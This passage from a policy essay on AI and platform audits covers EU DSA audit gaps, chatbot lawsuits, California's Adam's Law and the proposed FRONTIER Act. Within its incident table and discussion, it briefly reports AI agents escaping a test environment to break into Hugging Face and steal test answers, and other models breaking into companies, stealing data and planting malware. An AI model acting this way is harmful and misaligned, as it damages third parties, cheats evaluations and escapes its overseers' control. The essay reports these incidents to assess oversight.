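The law lets a platform remove confidential or security-sensitive information from the public version of its audit, but the Commission gets the full version. The biggest gaps in the reports are the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion because the Commission was investigating the same subjects. EY did this for 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG for six of TikTok's. The firms reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group they belong to had recommended this approach.

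Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding an audit conclusion on a matter the Commission is investigating, and the policy is hard to defend. The Commission usually investigates where it suspects the worst problems, so the public gets no audit conclusion where one would be most useful. An auditor could give its conclusion and add that an investigation was under way.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never provided the assessment. FTI also objected to how X treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy purely as a safeguard and hadn't examined how it could also increase risk.

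X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO reached no conclusion on matters under investigation. In KPMG's comparison, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round. X may have improved, but the change of auditor makes it impossible to tell from the reports. Switching firms was legal, and some other EU audit rules require it.

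### Whether the Commission or the platforms acted

By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises from TikTok and LinkedIn and one with the €120 million fine on X. None of these outcomes can have begun with an audit, because TikTok and LinkedIn made their changes in mid-2024, before any audit report was public, and the Commission had been investigating X since 2023. Albert notes that the fine on X rests on the Commission's own findings.

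Audits may still have helped officials in ways that outsiders can't see. The Commission receives the full reports and could use them to decide what to ask next. But no published decision shows that an audit finding led to a penalty, so platforms have little reason to fear such findings.

The evidence on whether audits changed platforms' conduct is mixed. The improvement in advertising libraries looks real, because outsiders can check whether a library contains the required information. But the Commission was also investigating several platforms' libraries at the time, so the audits may not have caused the improvement. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' first and second risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Required audits seem to have worked best on duties that an auditor can check against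 a list.

The third round, for 2025–26, covers more than the earlier rounds. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, it is expected to include researchers' access to data and a code on disinformation. Auditors may also use new guidelines on protecting children. Of these additions, the guidelines matter most for audit quality because they provide a benchmark that the platforms didn't write.

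### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot under these rules. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the company has until January 2027 to comply. The first designated platforms published their audits 19 months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around the end of March 2028.

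Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. The most important for users may be how an auditor handles health risks. Companies must assess systemic risks that include harm to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being, so conversations with suicidal users should count. If ChatGPT's auditor works as EY did in 2024, it will check that OpenAI wrote an assessment of this risk and linked it to some safeguards, but it may never test those safeguards in a long conversation with the chatbot.

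### Where each system broke down

"Audits don't work" is too broad a conclusion from this record, because the two systems failed at different stages.

| Stage | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: who owes an audit | Employers decide whether the law covers them | Clear, because the Commission names the companies |
| Auditing: what the auditor checks | A precise but narrow test, often with missing data | Many duties, but mostly procedures and documents |
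| Publication: what the public sees | Reports scattered across websites, some overwritten | Long reports with vague methods and missing conclusions |
| Enforcement: what follows | The city found one possible breach where the state found 17 | No known penalty based on an audit finding |

New York's greatest failure was scope, because even perfect auditors could do nothing about employers that never hired one. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement of which hiring tools it uses and why each is or isn't covered by the law. A false statement would be a breach the city could prove. A central register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

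Europe's greatest failure was in the auditing. The auditing needs official benchmarks, a ban on skipping subjects under investigation, and some limit on companies replacing auditors who criticize them. Publishing more wouldn't help much, because the audit firms never reached the missing conclusions.

Both systems also allow audit-washing, in which a company benefits from a weak audit. One hiring-software vendor wrote that its legally required audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

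### What Illinois could settle

Illinois's audits of frontier developers, due to start in 2028, should avoid New York's confusion over which companies are covered, since only a few will be and most of them are well known. But the audits could repeat Europe's problems, because the developers will choose their auditors and publish only a summary.

The most useful figure would be the number of failures auditors found that nobody outside the company had known about. The state's attorney general could publish this number each year, along with how many of them the developer left out of its summary. The next year's audit would show how many the developer had fixed. The attorney general could also record which developers changed auditors after a critical report, and whether the new auditor looked at the same problems.

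Serious incidents would be a harder test of the audits. Suppose that by the end of 2030 Illinois has 24 audits from eight developers, and six serious incidents have become public. If auditors had reported the relevant weakness before five of the six incidents, it would be hard to dismiss the audits as paperwork. But if they had examined that weakness and found no problem in five cases, it would be hard to argue that the audits were more than paperwork. Six cases are too few for statistics, but investigators could study each one closely.

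Showing that the audits changed anything will be harder. The same developers also face federal pressure, European rules and lawsuits, and there is no similar group of unaudited developers for comparison. Researchers could instead compare how well each company keeps its audited and unaudited promises. Illinois's auditors will check promises about catastrophic risks, but most promises about suicidal users or emotional dependence will go unaudited. If companies began keeping only the audited promises more reliably, the audits would probably deserve some credit. Someone would have to start measuring both kinds in 2027, before the first audits begin.

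## Whether audits can reduce reliance on lawsuits

Audits could reduce reliance on lawsuits by finding faults early enough for companies to fix them before anyone is hurt, or by informing the public of harms that would otherwise stay in company files until a judge ordered their release. Either would improve on a system in which families often can't demand answers until a relative has died.

### How harms have come to light

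The eight cases below illustrate the different ways the public has learned of harm from algorithms and AI, but they don't show how often each way works.

| Case | Route | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 2026 | Victim | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later |
| Anthropic's models broke into three companies, 2026 | Company | Anthropic found the break-ins months later in its own records |
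| Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, 2020 | Users | Users noticed the pattern, and Twitter confirmed it |
| A reoffending score falsely flagged Black defendants more often, 2016 | Journalists | ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did |
| Face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women, 2018 | Researchers | *Gender Shades* tested three companies' products |
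| American Airlines' booking system favoured its own flights, 1980s | Audit | An audit found its flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or dearer |
| Meta ended a study of Facebook's effect on users, 2020 | Lawsuit | A court filing described the study in November 2025 |
| Adam Raine, 16, died after months of talking to ChatGPT, 2025 | Family, then lawsuit | His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued |

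The airline and Twitter cases come from the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. The airline's president defended the ranking to Congress as the competitive reason for building the system, and regulators later restricted the practice. An audit can therefore lead to a rule without a lawsuit.

No single source gave a full account of the Hugging Face break-in. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the attack came from its models. Outside investigators later showed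 that far more agents had taken part than previously believed.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. They are arguing for their own proposal, since both have promoted licensed private verifiers for years. They are also a little unfair to Hugging Face, which went public before OpenAI did and might eventually have traced the attack without help. But their argument fits Anthropic's break-ins well. Nobody detected those at the time, although the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic found them by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement. An auditor with the same records could have found them months earlier.

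The public wouldn't necessarily have learned more from mandatory incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The report would be confidential, and Congress and the president would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Officials would probably have heard about Hugging Face quickly, but Anthropic's 72 hours would not have started until it looked at its own logs.

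### What the social-media cases brought out

Lawsuits over social media and children show what discovery can add when a company has studied its own product. Families, school districts and states accuse Meta, YouTube and other companies of designing products that hook and harm children. In October 2022 judges grouped the federal cases in one California court, while similar cases proceeded in a state court in Los Angeles. The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* (2026) describes how both sets of cases brought out documents that embarrassed the companies. The title comes from an internal chat in which Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug.

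The study in the table matters more than the chat. In 2020 Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and it then ended the project. The plaintiffs say Meta suppressed evidence of harm, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The public first read about this in a plaintiffs' brief in November 2025, five years after the study and three years after judges had grouped the cases. Even then, the public could read only the plaintiffs' description, because the underlying documents were still sealed and Meta objected to releasing some of them.

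On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles plaintiff had started using Instagram at nine and was 20 when the jury ruled. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. In August Meta settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The settlement also ended a trial, which was the most direct way for any evidence the states had not yet presented to become public.

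Meta had an outside auditor, EY, for part of this period. EY's first audit of Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared in November 2024, a year before the plaintiffs' brief, and did not reveal the study. It isn't quite fair to hold this against EY, because the study predated the period it audited. But an auditor could ask for a list of every safety study the company has cancelled, and such a list might have made this study public some years sooner.

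Disclosures outside the courts also helped the lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave The Wall Street Journal internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and many of the suits followed. If an auditor had published the same research, the lawsuits would probably have come sooner, without any drop in their number.

### What the chatbot cases brought out

The chatbot cases became public much faster because the families already had the main evidence. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued that October. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Both complaints quoted at length from the boys' conversations, which the families could read without a judge's order.

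The Raines alleged that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. An auditor who traced a sample of flags, as Tarn's did in the invented example, would have asked what happened after each one. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, saying that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Whether or not OpenAI was responsible, users learned that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations only when the company acknowledged it on the day the Raines sued.

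The Character.AI case shows how a settlement can limit what the public learns from a lawsuit. In January 2026, Setzer's mother and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, on undisclosed terms. There was no trial, and the public saw little of what discovery might have produced. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so the suits may have done more to change the product than to inform the public about it.

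On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had just settled. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Most of what the public knows about these cases still consists of allegations.

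Secrecy is already in dispute. Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) reports that a judge rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy in lawsuits over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and ordered the release of key chatbot transcripts. This account comes from one small outlet, so it warrants some caution.

How long evidence takes to become public depends on who holds it. The families' conversations became public in four to eight months, while Meta's study took five years. Audits can help most with evidence that only the company has.

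### Which of these harms an audit would cover

An audit can't replace a lawsuit over a harm it doesn't examine. The FRONTIER Act's reviews cover only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The bill covers almost none of the harms in the chatbot lawsuits. Even the Tumbler Ridge attack would not qualify, because it caused fewer than 50 casualties and the attacker used guns, which are not among the weapons the bill covers. A licensed verifier who came across an internal study on emotional dependence would have no duty to report it.

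California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The office of Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote the bill, says it is named after Adam Raine, whose parents backed it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call it the only American law that requires both risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots for child safety. It probably also covers general-purpose chatbots that can remember users and meet their social needs, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

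| Harm | FRONTIER Act reviews | Adam's Law audits |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | No | Yes |
| An adult's suicide after similar conversations | No | No |
| A chatbot company selling a child's personal data | No | Yes |
| Hiring software unfairly rejecting an applicant | No | No |
| AI agents breaking into another company | Yes, where the risk could reach the threshold | No |

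There is now at least one law whose audits cover the harm that American families are suing over. Getting that law took a lawsuit and a grieving family's campaign, which counts against the idea that audits will soon make such lawsuits unnecessary.

### How far Adam's Law goes

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that the law asks a lot of companies and that the public will see little of it. From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, or engaging in a dozen other kinds of behaviour. The auditor checks whether the company has policies and practices to meet these duties and whether it follows them.

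That is formally a compliance audit, but the law sets much of the standard, so a company can't pass by writing a weak policy. Tarn would have to show an auditor how it had tested its protections for suicidal teenagers, along with the results.

The audits have several gaps:

- **Timing.** The first are due by 1 January 2029, nearly four years after Adam Raine's death, and then every two years. A company must also get one before a major change that its own risk assessment says would increase the danger to children.
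- **Size.** Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Tarn would probably be one of them.
- **Access.** The auditor has a right to all the documents reasonably necessary for the work. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would also have a right to question staff and examine systems, which Adam's Law does not mention.
- **Publication.** The company posts a high-level summary. The state attorney general gets a fuller summary but can demand the whole report only "for cause", and must keep it confidential.

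The confidentiality rule seems particularly hard to justify, because an attorney general may not know there is cause to read a report until after reading it. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), an earlier California proposal, would have required companies to submit their audit reports to the state.

The law also contains two versions of its audit rules. The longer one bans financial ties between auditor and company and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It applies only if AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, does not take effect by January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405, so the shorter version should apply, and the auditors' independence will depend on the registry law.

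Adam's Law does not replace lawsuits with audits. A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke the main safety rules can sue for damages, and existing legal remedies remain available. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records will help the family's lawyers at least as much as they help auditors.

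### Shields for companies and immunity for auditors

Some proposals would have used audits to reduce lawsuits directly, by giving audited companies legal protection. Under an early version of California's SB 813, if a private body certified a developer's AI system, the developer would have gained a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

The bargain would have been attractive to Tarn. If a certifier had approved the chatbot after testing only short conversations, and a user had then died after a long one, the certificate could have made it much harder for the family to win, even though nobody had examined the fault at issue. The family might also have lost the case before discovery could show how narrow the test had been. Such legal protection is justified only when the audit is reliable, and AI auditing is still too immature to justify that much protection.

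The legislature dropped the shield. Under the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, a company's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Tarn could tell a jury about its audit, and the family could answer that the auditor had never tried a long conversation. This result is sensible because it gives a company some reward for getting a good audit and lets the other side expose a bad one.

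The FRONTIER Act would not shield developers from lawsuits, but it would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. That definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, so even extreme carelessness would not qualify.

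If a verifier ignored clear evidence that a model could escape its controls, and the model later caused $3 billion in damage to hospitals' computers without injuring anyone, the hospitals could not sue the verifier. If patients had died, their families could sue, but they would get no discovery until the verifier had had a chance to ask for dismissal and the judge had ruled. Like the parents suing Tarn, they would need files they couldn't yet demand.

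Verifiers arguably need some protection from liability. A verifier that earned $5 million for an assessment could not pay for a $3 billion disaster, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could ruin them. But a cap on damages would deal with that problem while still holding careless verifiers liable for part of the harm.

### What stays secret

The bill also limits what the public can learn from the reviews by exempting them from freedom-of-information requests and allowing redactions. Companies could black out their "risk-prevention mechanisms" in the public version, which would cover descriptions of safeguards that failed, the information the public would most want to read.

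A plaintiff's lawyer might see more, because the exemption applies to requests for government records and the bill doesn't make the company's own copy privileged in a lawsuit. The company and the verifier would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A judge could require the company to hand them over, probably under a protective order.

A journalist could therefore be refused a report that a plaintiff could obtain, though the plaintiff might have to keep it secret. Someone would still need to sue before the report was of use outside the government. If Congress wants audits to reduce reliance on lawsuits, the obvious first step would be to publish more of them.

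### Whether people could still sue under state law

Most American injury claims rest on state law, so a federal law that overrode it could reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting.

Ordinary injury suits should still be possible under the bill, because it preserves state laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description well. The bill separately preserves laws that protect minors from AI, so Adam's Law would probably remain in force. States could also require audits of how chatbots treat suicidal adults, since those audits would not concern catastrophic risk.

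The FRONTIER Act has no clause that expressly protects injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injury suits against their makers. The bill also uses the word "requirement", so if a model caused a catastrophe, its developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public amounted to a new state duty to disclose. The bill's clause on generally applicable laws is a good answer to this argument, though a court might take years to accept it. Adding a sentence saying that the bill does not affect claims for injury or death would prevent the dispute.

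### Why better audits could mean more lawsuits

Audits and lawsuits may strengthen each other. Suppose a faulty chatbot harms 1,000 people a year and 1% of them learn enough to sue, resulting in ten lawsuits. If audits halved the number of people harmed but also made enough information public for 4% of them to sue, the number of victims would fall to 500 and the number of lawsuits would double to 20.

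These figures are invented, but they show why the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of success. A better measure would be how often a lawsuit was the first anyone outside the company heard of a fault.

Companies may also worry that an audit will create evidence against them. If Tarn's auditor reports in March that the chatbot fails in long conversations, and a user dies in June after such a conversation, the report will be among the best evidence against Tarn because it proves that Tarn knew about the problem. Tarn's lawyers might therefore push for a narrow audit, ask the auditor to report problems by telephone, or tell engineers to write down as little as possible.

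The law already reduces this problem somewhat. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. If Tarn had fixed the fault in April, the same report would help its defence by showing that the company looked for problems and acted on them. The report mostly hurts a company that finds a fault and leaves it alone. Cases are more difficult when someone dies while the company is still working on a repair.

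### What environmental audits suggest

American states have already tried protecting audits from lawsuits. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and more than 20 states adopted some protection for companies that checked their own compliance with pollution rules. Some laws created a privilege, which keeps the audit out of court. Others gave immunity, which reduces or removes the penalty if the company reports a violation and fixes it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed privilege but has offered reduced penalties for self-reported violations since 1995.

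Supporters of the state laws said that companies wouldn't look for violations if the results could be used against them. The evidence for this is weak. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities and found little sign that the laws had led to more auditing. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, over 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

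*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined actual disclosures and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Fear of getting caught and the offer of immunity both seem to have encouraged disclosure, and neither requires keeping the audit secret.

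More auditing may not have reduced pollution, either. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford studied compliance with hazardous-waste rules at factories in Michigan, which had an audit protection law. In 2011 they reported no significant long-term improvement in compliance at the factories that audited themselves.

These studies concern voluntary checks by a company's own staff or consultants, usually against rules with measurable limits. If an outside audit is required, Tarn can't skip it to avoid the legal risk, but it can still be less candid, and none of these studies measured candor well. I don't expect a privilege to do much for AI, but the evidence is too indirect to rule that out.

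A 2005 federal law gives medicine a narrower form of protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and that analysis generally stays out of court, though the patient's medical records don't. An AI version could protect an engineer's written speculation to an auditor about why a safeguard failed, but leave the logs, test results and unreviewed flags open to discovery. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents count as analysis, and AI companies would surely do the same. Lowering penalties for faults that a company reports and repairs quickly would be simpler, and somewhat better evidence supports it.

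### What would settle the matter

Adam's Law will make it possible to compare audited and unaudited companies. Between 2029 and 2032, chatbot companies with at least $500 million in revenue will need child-safety audits, while smaller companies will have the same safety duties without the audits. Researchers could collect every serious fault affecting children that becomes public in those years and record whether an audit, a lawsuit or some other route exposed it first.

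Suppose lawsuits were first to expose 12 of 20 faults at the smaller companies, but only 4 of 20 at the audited ones. That would be good evidence that audits were catching some faults that lawsuits would otherwise have exposed first. If lawsuits came first in 12 of 20 cases in both groups, the audits would have added little. Large companies also attract more journalists and lawyers, which could affect this comparison. Researchers should therefore also compare faults affecting children with faults affecting adults at the same large companies, since the law requires no audits for adults.

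The dates would matter as much as the route, so for each lawsuit researchers could record when the harm began, when the company first knew, when an auditor first reported it and when the public found out. Judges could help by letting researchers compare sealed documents with earlier audit reports. If an auditor had seen a document like Meta's cancelled study but left it out of the public summary, the remedy would be better publication, whereas auditors would need better access if the company had never shown it to them.

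Candour is harder to measure, but auditors could count how many safety studies a company starts, finishes and abandons each year. A sharp fall in the number of studies after the first lawsuit to use an audit as evidence would support the companies' case for some protection. California would need to start collecting these figures before 2029 to have a baseline for comparison.
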